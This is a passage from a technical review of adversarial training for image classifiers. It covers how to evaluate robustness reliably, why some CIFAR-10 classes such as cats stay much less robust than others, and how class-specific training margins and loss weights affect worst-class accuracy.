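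The feature-scattering defence showed the same pattern in Croce and Hein's tests, with 64.4% accuracy under APGD-CE and 37.3% under targeted APGD-DLR. The gap between these attacks was 2.2 points for TRADES and 0.5 for the standard model from Mądry and colleagues. Any method that reweights or reshapes the cross-entropy needs a test with a loss based on score differences, because its training prepared it for attacks on the cross-entropy.

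### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A model can also lose some of its genuine robustness as training continues. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. The reported robustness then depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, the developer tests.

The *PRBench* paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a bound on the gap between training and test loss for standard adversarial training. With many training images, it is roughly

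$$\frac{2L\,(4B\epsilon + 2L)\,T}{\psi}$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $L$ and $B$ measure how sensitive the model and its gradients are, and $\psi$ measures the smoothness of the loss. The bound grows with longer training and a larger budget, and more training images don't remove it. This matches what developers see, but the bound is still positive when $\epsilon$ is zero, so it doesn't show that the attack causes the overfitting.

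The choice of checkpoint can decide which method looks better. In the comparison described earlier, friendly adversarial training trailed standard adversarial training by about five points at the best checkpoints but nearly matched it at the final ones. A paper that compared its own method's best checkpoint with another method's final one could therefore report a gain that comes only from stopping earlier.

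Developers should choose the checkpoint on validation images and report its accuracy on separate test images. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally robust, with a true accuracy near 50%, and the developer picks the one with the highest score on 10,000 test images. Luck could add up to about 0.9 points to that score. The validation attack matters too, because choosing by ten-step PGD favours checkpoints with masked gradients, as it did for Li and colleagues. Running a short Square Attack on the best few candidates helps guard against this and takes little compute.

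### Which tests to run, and in what order

The following order starts with the cheapest tests. The first three can use a random sample of about 1,000 test images.

1. **More steps and restarts.** Run PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, once with cross-entropy and once with the C&W loss. Try step sizes of a tenth of the budget, a quarter of it and twice the budget. On a healthy model, the largest step usually works worst. On several models with masked gradients, Croce and Hein found that it worked best, because the attack had effectively become a random search.
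2. **A gradient-free attack.** Run Square Attack with 5,000 queries. It has less information than PGD, so it should fool fewer images. If it fools clearly more, the gradients are misleading.
3. **Larger budgets, until accuracy reaches zero.** With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so a model that predicts more than one class must have a robust accuracy of zero. If accuracy stays well above zero, the attack is failing. Include a few small budgets too. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. The FGSM-trained model of Teymourian and colleagues failed this check, with a sharp drop at 2/255 and high accuracy at 6/255.
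4. **Several seeds.** Train at least three models and report each result. This shows how reliable the method is, but it may miss a rare failure. If one run in ten is masked, three seeds include a masked run only 27% of the time. The developer must therefore test the exact model that will go into use.

A model that passes is ready for AutoAttack on the full test set. This takes up to 1,000 APGD steps per image, plus the FAB and Square attacks, compared with 20 steps for the usual PGD test.

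Developers can use RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to check the testing program itself. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each of more than 120 models. A developer can download a listed model and see whether the program reproduces its AutoAttack score. If the lowest known accuracy is below that score, another attack has lowered the model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, and similar models need to be tested with that attack too.

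### One test budget for every class

A model trained with different margins for different classes needs the same test budget for every class, because a smaller budget makes the test easier.

Testing each class at its own margin can make equally robust classes look very different. One of Ding and colleagues' models, trained with standard adversarial training at 8/255, was 67.7% accurate at a test budget of 4/255, 46.5% at 8/255 and 26.6% at 12/255. If a developer trained ships with a margin of 4/255 and cats with 12/255, but both classes still had these accuracies, testing each at its own margin would give 67.7% for ships and 26.6% for cats. That 41-point gap would come entirely from the different test budgets, since both classes would score 46.5% at 8/255.

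With class-specific budgets, a developer could also raise every score by training and testing with smaller margins. If the margins were zero, the "robust" accuracy would be the natural accuracy. These budgets don't describe a realistic attacker either, because someone who can change a picture of a cat by eight levels can usually do the same to a picture of a ship.

The tester also needs to attack every class with the same budget to see the side effects of a larger margin. Training with a larger margin for cats can push the decision boundary towards dogs, making dogs easier to attack. If the tester uses a smaller budget for dogs, the results may not show this loss of robustness.

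It is best to report every class at several common budgets, such as 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, because the ranking of classes or methods may change between them. The baseline needs the same attack, budgets and rule for choosing a checkpoint. A different budget for one class is reasonable only if the threat differs, for example because a perturbation of 8/255 would change what its low-contrast images show. The developer should then state the exception in the threat model before training and apply it to the baseline too.

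## Why some classes are less robust than others

Even when every class faces the same attack, adversarially trained models do much better on some classes than on others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 twice, once in the ordinary way and once with standard adversarial training. They then measured the error on each class, using 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the robust error:

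| Class | Natural error, ordinary training | Natural error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Boundary error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 34.4% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% | 32.8% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 33.2% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 38.9% |
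| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 39.5% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 45.1% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 47.9% |

With ordinary training, the attack succeeds on every image of every class. Adversarial training makes all ten classes more robust, but the model withstands the attack on 66% of car images and only 17% of cat images.

The boundary error in the last column is the robust error minus the natural error. The model's robust error is 48 points higher on cats than on cars, and about 29 of those points come from images that it misclassifies without any attack. The model recognises deer better than it recognises dogs, but its boundary error is highest on deer.

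Adversarial training seems mostly to magnify differences in difficulty between classes that already exist under ordinary training. The gap in natural error between cats and cars is 9.5 percentage points with ordinary training and 28.7 with adversarial training, but cats have about six times the error of cars in both models, and the order of the classes is nearly the same. Xu and colleagues describe the class differences under ordinary training as negligible, which fits the smaller gap in percentage points but not the ratio.

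The pattern also appears with other networks and datasets. With a wider 28-layer network, Xu and colleagues again found a 48-point gap in robust error between cats and cars. On SVHN, the robust error ranged from 39% for the digit 1 to 74% for the digit 8. They also found large class differences with $\ell_2$ attacks and with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input and can guarantee that small perturbations will not change the prediction. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats with a ResNet-18.

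TRADES also leaves some classes much less robust than others. In the CIFAR-10 baseline of Lee and colleagues, cited in the introduction, average robust accuracy was 49.8% and worst-class robust accuracy was 21.3%. On STL-10, the figures were 31.4% and 7.7%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, warn that the average can give a false sense of security, because an attacker can concentrate on the vulnerable class. Against the CIFAR-10 baseline, an attacker who can choose which class to perturb would succeed about 79% of the time, compared with about 50% across all classes.

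### How precisely one class can be measured

If a class has $n$ test images and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives the 1.3 percentage points mentioned in the introduction for a CIFAR-10 class with accuracy near 21%, and at most 0.5 points for the average over all 10,000 test images.

Training adds more variation. Lee and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and averaged the results from the last five epochs of each run, for a total of 15 models per method. For the TRADES baseline on CIFAR-10, they report a spread of 1.2 points in worst-class robust accuracy and 0.2 points in average robust accuracy. A single run can therefore easily make a method look a point or two better on the worst class than it is.

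Averaging over models reduces the variation from training but not the sampling error, because all 15 models are tested on the same 1,000 cat images. Consecutive checkpoints from one run are also very similar, so the 15 models give less information than 15 separate runs would.

Picking the worst class after the test makes its accuracy look lower than it is. Suppose all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had the same true robust accuracy of 25.6%, the average for the TRADES baseline. With only 100 test images per class, chance alone would put the lowest measured class at about 15%. The baseline's worst class scored 1.3%, so the disparity is real, but part of the gap between that class and the average comes from picking the lowest score. On CIFAR-10, the same effect lowers the worst class's measured accuracy by only two or three points.

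A developer can avoid this bias by identifying the worst class on validation images and then measuring its accuracy on the test set. When a dataset has many small classes, it is also better to report the average accuracy of the worst ten. In CIFAR-100, ten classes have 1,000 test images in total, the same number as one class in CIFAR-10.

### Greater variation within a class

Xu and colleagues propose that a model does worse on classes whose images vary more. They study two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions centred at $\theta = (\eta, \dots, \eta)$ and $-\theta$. The standard deviation is $K\sigma$ for the first class and $\sigma$ for the second, with $K > 1$. They compare the linear classifier with the lowest natural error to the one with the lowest robust error, for any $\ell_\infty$ budget below $\eta$. They prove that the robust classifier has a higher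 natural error on the spread-out class and a lower one on the compact class.

In an example with a single feature, the spread-out class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the compact class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 1.

| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| Natural error, spread-out class | 3.0% | 4.7% |
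| Natural error, compact class | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Robust error, spread-out class | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Robust error, compact class | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The ordinary classifier puts its boundary nearer the compact class, whose inputs rarely lie far from their centre. An attack can therefore push many of these inputs across the boundary. Moving the boundary towards the spread-out class lowers the compact class's robust error by about six points and raises the spread-out class's by about four. Because the average robust error falls, a training method that minimises it moves the boundary this way, leaving the spread-out class less robust than it was with the ordinary classifier.

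In this model, adversarial training lowers the natural error of the easier class, which did not happen for any class in the CIFAR-10 table. Xu and colleagues therefore add many weak features that the attacker can reverse, as in the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues. Both classes then lose natural accuracy, but the spread-out class provably loses more.

In the model, unequal variation is enough to produce a disparity, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether cat images actually vary more than car images in the relevant sense.

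### Nearness to other classes

Lee and colleagues emphasise the distance between classes more. They start from nearly the same Gaussian model but let the centre of the compact class move farther away, to $-\alpha\theta$ with $\alpha \ge 1$. Their Theorem 1 states that the error on the spread-out class falls as $\alpha$ grows, both for the ordinary classifier without an attack and for the robust classifier under attack. Theorem 2 states that the gap between the two classes' errors also shrinks.

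Distance and budget enter the robust errors only through one quantity, which is half the distance between the centres along each coordinate, minus the budget:

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta - \epsilon$$

A budget of 1 therefore has the same effect as moving each class one unit towards the other. In the single-feature example, the centres are six units apart and the robust errors are 12.1% and 4.8%. If the centres were eight units apart, the robust errors would be 3.0% and 1.3%, the same as the ordinary classifier's natural errors when the centres are six units apart.

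These theorems still depend on one class being more spread out, so they don't replace the variance explanation. Two classes are equally far from each other, so if they had the same variance, they would have the same error at any distance. Distance alone can create a hard class only when there are at least three classes. Suppose trucks, cats and dogs are centred at −6, 0 and 4 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 1, the robust errors are 2.3% for trucks, 18.1% for cats and 15.9% for dogs. Cats do worst because they have a neighbour on each side.

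The best evidence for the role of distance is an experiment in which Lee and colleagues kept the cat images the same but changed the other classes. They trained one TRADES model on cats, dogs, horses, deer and birds, and another on cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first model and the highest in the second. Variation among the cat images, which were the same in both, cannot explain the change by itself.

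In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained each model to separate birds from one other class, which was deer, horses or trucks (in order of increasing distance from birds). They chose these three classes because models separate any two of them with nearly equal accuracy on each, which suggests that the three are about equally difficult. When the other class was farther from birds, accuracy on birds was higher and the accuracy gap between the two classes was smaller. These results agree with both theorems, but they cover only three pairs of classes.

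They also compared each class's robust accuracy with its average distance from the other classes and with its variance. Accuracy rose with distance but had no visible relationship with variance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured both quantities in the TRADES model's last layer of features. If a model confuses cats with dogs, their features will tend to be close together, whatever the reason for the confusion. The variance of these features may also differ greatly from the variance of the images, which the Gaussian model describes.

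Zhi and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by using two models. In the features of an ordinary model, cats were near dogs, birds and deer, and far from cars and trucks. When they attacked a separate, adversarially trained model, it mostly confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. They acknowledge that the projection they used to plot the features can distort large distances, but the confusion counts do not depend on the projection.

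The CIFAR-10 table fits this account fairly well. The average robust error is 65% for the six animals and 41% for the four vehicles. Horses are an exception, with an error only two points above that of planes. The closeness of cats and dogs to each other also does not explain why the robust error is 16 points higher for cats. Cats may have more near neighbours, or their images may vary more. The evidence suggests that nearness is the main cause on CIFAR-10, and differences in how much each class's images vary may be a second.

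A developer can check for this cause by counting how often the model gives each wrong label to attacked images of the least robust class. If most errors go to one or two similar classes, the boundaries with those classes need attention.

### Unequal numbers of training images

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, study a third possible cause, which is that one class has more examples than another. They assume two Gaussian classes with the same variance, of which one is $R$ times as common. Any classifier that minimises the average error then favours the common class, and they prove that the robust classifier does so more strongly. The boundary shifts towards the rare class by

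$$\frac{\log R}{2s}$$

where $s$ measures how well separated the classes are for that classifier. An attack reduces $s$, so the same imbalance causes a larger shift.

In their worked example, one class is 7.4 times as common as the other. Each input has four strong features, which the attacker can weaken, and 48 weak ones, which the attacker can reverse. For the ordinary classifier, each class centre is four standard deviations from the midpoint and the imbalance shifts the boundary by only 0.25 standard deviations, so both classes have a natural error below 0.1%. The robust classifier uses only the strong features, so the centres are two standard deviations from the midpoint. But $s$ is now only 0.5, so the boundary also shifts by two standard deviations and passes through the centre of the rare class. The classifier therefore gets half of that class wrong even without an attack.

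Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on artificial data and MNIST, and a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes, with $R$ up to 10. Whenever the classes were unequal, adversarial training widened the gap in natural accuracy between them. This extra gap grew with $R$ on artificial data and MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it fell almost to zero when $R$ was 5 or 10, because the ordinary classifier was already wrong on nearly every image of the rare class.

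They attribute the CIFAR-10 result to data more scattered than a Gaussian. For the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, they prove that both classifiers completely ignore the rare class once $R$ is large enough. When the classes are far apart compared with the imbalance, adversarial training can even narrow the gap. The effect of imbalance therefore depends on the data. These results cover only natural accuracy.

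Class imbalance cannot explain why the models in the CIFAR-10 table do badly on cats, because every class in that dataset has 5,000 training images. In the Gaussian model of Hu and colleagues, the two classes would have equal errors if they were equally common. Imbalance matters for developers who collect their own images, and a rare class in their data may also resemble a common one.

### Larger training budgets

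If a budget acts like a reduction in distance, training with a larger one should widen the gap between classes. Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), found that it does. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training at four budgets and tested every model with FGSM at 16/255. The last column converts the variance they report into a standard deviation:

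| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11.1 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15.4 points |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 17.7 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 19.7 points |

Increasing the perturbation budget in training from the smallest value to the largest raised average robust accuracy by 12 points and robust accuracy on ships by 28, but lowered robust accuracy on cats by 4. Training on stronger attacks therefore made cats easier to attack, as it did the spread-out class in the single-feature example.

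The fall in accuracy for cats is more informative than the rise in the standard deviation. When a model fails on nearly every image, its class accuracies are all close to zero and cannot differ much. For instance, the model trained at 4/255 had an average accuracy of only 3.3% under 20-step PGD at 16/255. Compared with such a model, a better one will show a larger spread even if no class gets worse.

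Ma and colleagues report the same trend for TRADES and for CIFAR-100. The effect was smaller in a wide 32-layer network, where the standard deviation under FGSM at 16/255 rose only from 15.2 to 16.5 points. All of their tests used budgets of 16/255 or 20/255, so they don't show how much a larger training budget would hurt the cat class at the usual 8/255.

Ma and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes, the variance of robust accuracy across classes grows with the training budget. Hu and colleagues found errors in the proof of another theorem in the same paper, so its experiments deserve more weight than its theory.

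### Larger values of beta

The other way to train TRADES more strongly is to raise $\beta$. Lee and colleagues measured worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four values and also for standard adversarial training:

| Training method | Worst-class natural accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Average minus worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 74.7% | 16.0% | 27.7 points |
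| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 70.6% | 21.1% | 27.5 points |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 65.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 points |
| TRADES, $\beta = 9$ | 63.0% | 20.9% | 29.0 points |
| Standard adversarial training | 64.6% | 18.3% | 30.4 points |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 adds five points to worst-class robust accuracy. Raising it further has no measurable effect, since the results for 3, 6 and 9 differ by less than the variation between runs. But natural accuracy on the worst class falls another 7.6 points between 3 and 9. If the same class is worst on both measures, as cats were for Xu and colleagues, its boundary error shrinks over that range by about as much as its natural error grows.

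A developer who cares about the worst class has little reason to set $\beta$ above 3. Raising it from 3 to the usual 6 increases average robust accuracy by about one point but lowers the worst class's natural accuracy by five points.

The table also shows that TRADES at $\beta = 3$ has almost the same average accuracies as standard adversarial training, but its accuracy on the worst class is six points higher without an attack and nearly three points higher under attack. This may be because TRADES also trains on clean images with their true labels, which helps the model keep recognising a class whose attacked images look like those of neighbouring classes.

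General improvements to training raise worst-class accuracy without closing the gap between it and the average. When Lee and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a wide 28-layer network, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.3% to 26.2%, but average robust accuracy rose by nearly as much and was still 28 points higher. In a separate pair of runs, weight averaging added 1.7 points to both the worst-class and average accuracy. To bring cats closer to the average, a developer has to treat them differently from the other classes during training.

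## What happens when classes are trained with different margins

The most direct way to treat cats differently is to give them a larger or smaller class margin, $\epsilon_y$, than the other classes. In theory, a larger margin pushes the decision boundary away from a class, making that class more robust and its neighbours less robust. Experiments with two classes confirm this. With ten classes, the result depends on the training loss, and researchers disagree about whether a hard class needs a larger or smaller margin.

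### How far the boundary moves

Lee and colleagues analyse two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance. Each of the $d$ input features has mean $\eta$ in the positive class and $-\eta$ in the negative class. In training, the attacker can move positive inputs by up to $\epsilon_+$ and negative inputs by up to $\epsilon_-$, and both margins are smaller than $\eta$.

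The best attack moves every input straight towards the other class. The classifier therefore sees the positive class centred at $\eta - \epsilon_+$ and the negative class at $-\eta + \epsilon_-$. Because the two classes are equally common and equally spread out, the boundary with the lowest average error lies halfway between these centres:

$$b = \frac{(\eta - \epsilon_+) + (-\eta + \epsilon_-)}{2} = -\frac{\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-}{2}$$

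The boundary is at zero when the two classes have equal margins. Otherwise, it moves away from the class with the larger margin by half the difference between the margins.

This result is Theorem 3 in the paper, but the theorem's wording contains a mistake. In the sentence that introduces the result, the natural error rises for the class with the larger margin and falls for the other class. The equation directly below it has the opposite, with a lower error for the class with the larger margin. The equation is correct, and the proof and later discussion agree with it.

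Suppose there is a single feature, with the classes centred at 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The positive class has a training margin of 1.0 and the negative class 0.5. After the attack, the centres are at 1 and −1.5, so the boundary is at −0.25. Both classes then face the same test budget of 0.75:

| | Positive class | Negative class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural error, equal margins | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
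| Natural error, margins of 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Robust error, equal margins | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Robust error, margins of 1.0 and 0.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 11.3% |

Robust accuracy rises by 3.9 points on the positive class and falls by 5.3 points on the negative class. Average robust accuracy falls slightly because the boundary was already in the best place for two equally difficult classes.

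In the general case, with $\Delta = \epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-$, a test budget of $\epsilon$ for both classes, and $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the robust errors are

$$R_+ = \Phi\Big(-\sqrt{d}\,\big(\eta - \epsilon + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)\Big), \qquad R_- = \Phi\Big(-\sqrt{d}\,\big(\eta - \epsilon - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)\Big)$$

Only the difference between the training margins affects the classifier. Margins of 1.4 and 0.9 would give the same classifier as 1.0 and 0.5. A developer who wants to protect one class can therefore raise its margin or lower its neighbour's.

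Because of the factor $\sqrt{d}$, a given difference matters more when there are more features. With nine features, a difference of 0.5 moves the boundary by 0.75 standard deviations, three times as far as with one feature. The features of real images are not independent in this way, but the formula suggests that a difference of one or two brightness levels could matter.

### When one class is harder than the other

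In the previous section's example, the spread-out class was centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the compact class at −3 with a standard deviation of 1. With a shared margin of 1, their robust errors at a test budget of 1 were 12.1% and 4.8%. Increasing the spread-out class's margin to 1.33 and reducing the compact class's to 0.67 moves the boundary from −0.34 to −0.67. Both classes then have a robust error of 9.1%, which removes the gap and raises the average only slightly, from 8.5%.

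With three or more classes, it matters which boundary moves. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three Gaussian classes on a line, where the middle class is the hardest and one of its neighbours is closer than the other. They argue that moving the nearer boundary is more efficient.

The trucks, cats and dogs of the previous section, centred at −6, 0 and 4, show how large the difference can be. Suppose the developer wants to reduce the robust error on cats by two points, from 18.1% to 16.1%:

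| Boundary that moves | Distance it must move | Increase in the neighbour's robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.09 | 2.2 points |
| Cats and trucks | 0.78 | 8.8 points |

Few attacked cat images are misclassified as trucks, so moving the boundary between those classes can't reduce the error on cats much. The gains in this example also run out quickly, because dogs start with a robust error of 15.9%, and an increase of 2.2 points makes them the worst class, at 18.0%. Lee and colleagues accept that the worst class may change, but report a net improvement in their experiments.

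Raising the cats' margin moves both of their boundaries outwards, whereas lowering the dogs' margin moves only the boundary between cats and dogs. In a larger problem, lowering the dogs' margin would also weaken their boundaries with horses and deer, because a class's margin applies to all of its boundaries.

### Birds against cats

To test the theory on real images, Lee and colleagues trained three TRADES models to separate birds from cats in CIFAR-10. The training margins varied, but every test used 20-step PGD with a budget of 6/255 for both classes. Equal margins gave similar results for the two classes. When the margins were unequal, the class with the larger margin had better accuracy both with and without an attack.

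The improvement in natural accuracy is consistent with a shift in the decision boundary. If a larger margin only made the model less sensitive around each image, the robust accuracy of that class could rise without its natural accuracy improving.

When the experiment was repeated with standard adversarial training, the class with the larger margin again did better on both measures. For two classes, the effect therefore does not depend on which of the two losses is used. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of classes, and each class can lose part of its decision region to only one other class.

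### Ten classes with only the margins changed

DAFA, the training method of Lee and colleagues, starts with ordinary TRADES training and then gives each class a multiplier. The multiplier scales both the class's margin and its weight in the cross-entropy loss. DAFA raises the multipliers of hard classes and lowers those of similar, easier classes by the same total amount, so the average stays at 1.

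For instance, if cats had a multiplier of 1.2 and dogs had 0.9, the cats' margin would rise from 8 to 9.6 levels and the dogs' would fall to 7.2. In the two-Gaussian model, this would move the boundary between the two classes by 1.2 levels.

Lee and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately on CIFAR-10. The table shows worst-class robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack, with the same test budget for every class. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18 that reorders the operations inside each block.

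| What differs between classes | TRADES, ResNet-18 | TRADES, PreActResNet-18 | TRADES, wide 28-layer network | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 18.3% |
| Margins only | 23.6% | 23.7% | 28.8% | 15.2% |
| Loss weights only | 28.1% | 28.5% | 30.3% | 25.5% |
| Both | 30.5% | 30.9% | 34.2% | 21.8% |

Under TRADES, changing only the margins raised worst-class robust accuracy by 2.2 to 2.6 points and lowered average robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, a small loss of the kind the theory predicts. Results varied by about one point between individual models, so a gain in one network would be weak evidence. Similar gains in three networks are fairly convincing, though not fully independent, because all three were tested on the same images.

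Under standard adversarial training, the same kind of change lowered the worst class's robust accuracy by three points. Its natural accuracy fell much further, from 64.6% to 54.9%. Average robust accuracy rose slightly, from 48.7% to 48.9%, so the average alone would not show these losses.

This result contradicts the simple boundary-shift theory, under which the worst class should have gained on both measures, as it did with only two classes. Lee and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't apply to standard adversarial training with many classes.

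### Why clean images might matter

The proposed explanation is that TRADES trains on both clean and attacked images, while standard adversarial training uses only attacked ones. With two classes, such as cats and birds, this makes little difference. An attack moves every cat image towards the birds, so the clean cats are further from the birds than the attacked ones. A boundary that classifies the attacked cats correctly will usually classify the clean ones correctly too.

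With ten classes, different cat images move in different directions, and the region around the clean cat images may contain few training images. The model can then assign part of this region to a third class.

The line of trucks, cats and dogs illustrates how large the empty region could be. Suppose the attack moves each cat towards the nearer boundary. The boundaries are at −3 and 2, so cats to the left of −0.5 move towards trucks and the rest move towards dogs. With a margin of 1, no attacked cat ends up between −1.5 and 0.5, although 62% of clean cats are there. With a margin of 1.5, the gap runs from −2 to 1 and contains 82% of clean cats. On a line, trucks and dogs can't reach this gap without passing through the attacked cats, but in an image space with thousands of dimensions, another class could reach it by going around them.

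The cross-entropy term in TRADES trains the model on every clean cat image with the label "cat", which would prevent such a takeover. Natural accuracy under TRADES fits this account. When only the margins changed, the worst class's natural accuracy went from 66.4% to 66.7% with PreActResNet-18 and from 72.0% to 71.8% with the wide network. Neither network showed the ten-point fall that occurred under standard adversarial training.

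### The check with AVmixup

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation with adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup), which changes the images used in standard adversarial training. After the attack finds a perturbation $\delta$, the model trains on $x + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the training images are spread along the line from the clean image to the attacked one. In this experiment, each image kept its original label.

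| Training method | Worst-class natural accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.6% | 18.3% | 48.7% |
| Standard, unequal margins | 54.9% | 15.2% | 48.9% |
| AVmixup | 77.6% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| AVmixup, unequal margins | 74.6% | 16.4% | 41.8% |

With AVmixup, unequal margins raised worst-class robust accuracy by 1.9 points instead of lowering it by 3.0 points. The explanation predicts this change of sign, but for three reasons the result is only moderate evidence for it.

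The gain is small compared with the variation between models, which was a little over one point for each method. The worst class's natural accuracy still fell by three points. If training near the clean images had fully protected that region, natural accuracy should have stayed about the same, as it did under TRADES.

Most importantly, AVmixup also makes the training perturbations smaller. If $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average perturbation is half as large as in standard adversarial training. This could explain the result without a third class. Cats may be so close to other animals that a margin above 8/255 produces many attacked images that the model can't fit, and it stops learning to classify them correctly. Halving the average perturbation would make this less likely. The seven-point drop in average robust accuracy shows that AVmixup changes the training a great deal.

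A more direct test would count the labels the model gives to clean cat images. If a third class has moved into the region around these images, the additional errors should include classes that attacked cat images are not usually mistaken for. If the model has instead stopped fitting difficult cat images, most of the additional errors should be labels of dog or another nearby class. Another useful test would add the clean cross-entropy term to standard adversarial training without reducing any perturbation.

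The practical finding is better supported than the explanation. Results with TRADES do not justify giving hard classes larger margins in standard adversarial training.

### Margins compared with loss weights

In the TRADES experiments, changing the loss weights helped the worst class more than changing the margins did. With ResNet-18, worst-class robust accuracy rose by 6.8 points when only the weights changed and by 2.3 when only the margins changed. Changing both raised it by 9.2 points, close to the 9.1-point sum of the separate gains. With the wide network, changing both raised it by 8.0 points, more than the 6.6-point sum of the separate gains.

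Under standard adversarial training, the weights alone added 7.2 points, and adding the margins halved this gain. The weights also raised the worst class's natural accuracy from 64.6% to 69.1% without lowering the average natural accuracy. The weights are the safer of the two changes because they helped with both losses.

In the two-Gaussian model, class weights and class margins both work by moving the boundary. Giving a class $R$ times the weight has the same effect as making it $R$ times as common, which moves the boundary away from that class. In the example with centres at 2 and −2 and equal training margins of 0.75, a weight of 1.87 on the positive class moves the boundary to −0.25. The margins of 1.0 and 0.5 put the boundary in the same place, so the robust errors are also the same, at 6.7% and 15.9%.

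This equivalence makes the ablation harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues used the same multiplier for the weights and the margins, but a 20% larger weight and a 20% larger margin may not move a boundary equally far. The weights may have done better only because they moved the boundary further. A fair comparison would vary the size of each change separately and plot worst-class accuracy against average accuracy for both methods. If the two curves coincided, the choice between weights and margins would make little difference.

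In a real network, weights and margins also have different side effects. A larger weight on cats only makes the existing cat images count for more, while a larger margin also makes the attacked cat images harder to fit.

### Larger or smaller margins for hard classes

DAFA gives hard classes larger margins than similar, easier classes. FRL (fair robust learning), which Xu and colleagues proposed to reduce class differences, also gives hard classes larger margins. *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives larger margins to classes on which the model is already more robust, so the model trains on smaller perturbations for a hard class such as cats than for an easy class such as cars.

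CFA's rule resembles instance-adaptive adversarial training, but it sets a margin for each class instead of each example. Both methods have the same weakness, because they train for the least robustness where the model is weakest.

The rule is based on an experiment that repeats standard adversarial training with different budgets. Every class has the same budget within a run, and *CFA* compares each class's accuracy across runs. It concludes that different classes do best with different margins. The experiment by Ma and colleagues in the previous section had a similar design, and a larger shared budget made ships more robust but cats less robust.

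It is tempting to conclude from such a sweep that cats need a smaller margin than ships. This does not follow, because every class's margin changes at once. The example of the spread-out and compact classes shows how misleading the inference can be. The test budget is 1 in every row:

| Training margin, spread-out class | Training margin, compact class | Robust error, spread-out class | Robust error, compact class |
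|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 10.9% | 6.3% |

In the first three rows, the classes share a margin, and the harder, spread-out class does best when that margin is small. In the last two rows, the compact class keeps a margin of 1.0, and the spread-out class does better with a large margin. Using the shared-margin results to choose a margin of 0.5 for the spread-out class alone would raise its error from 12.1% to 13.5%.

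A sweep of shared budgets is therefore compatible with either direction. But the example is too simple to show that CFA's direction is wrong. It assumes that the model can always fit the attacked images and that a perturbed cat still looks like a cat. *CFA* also reports gains from changing only the margins, so the sweep is not its only evidence.

### What could reconcile the two results

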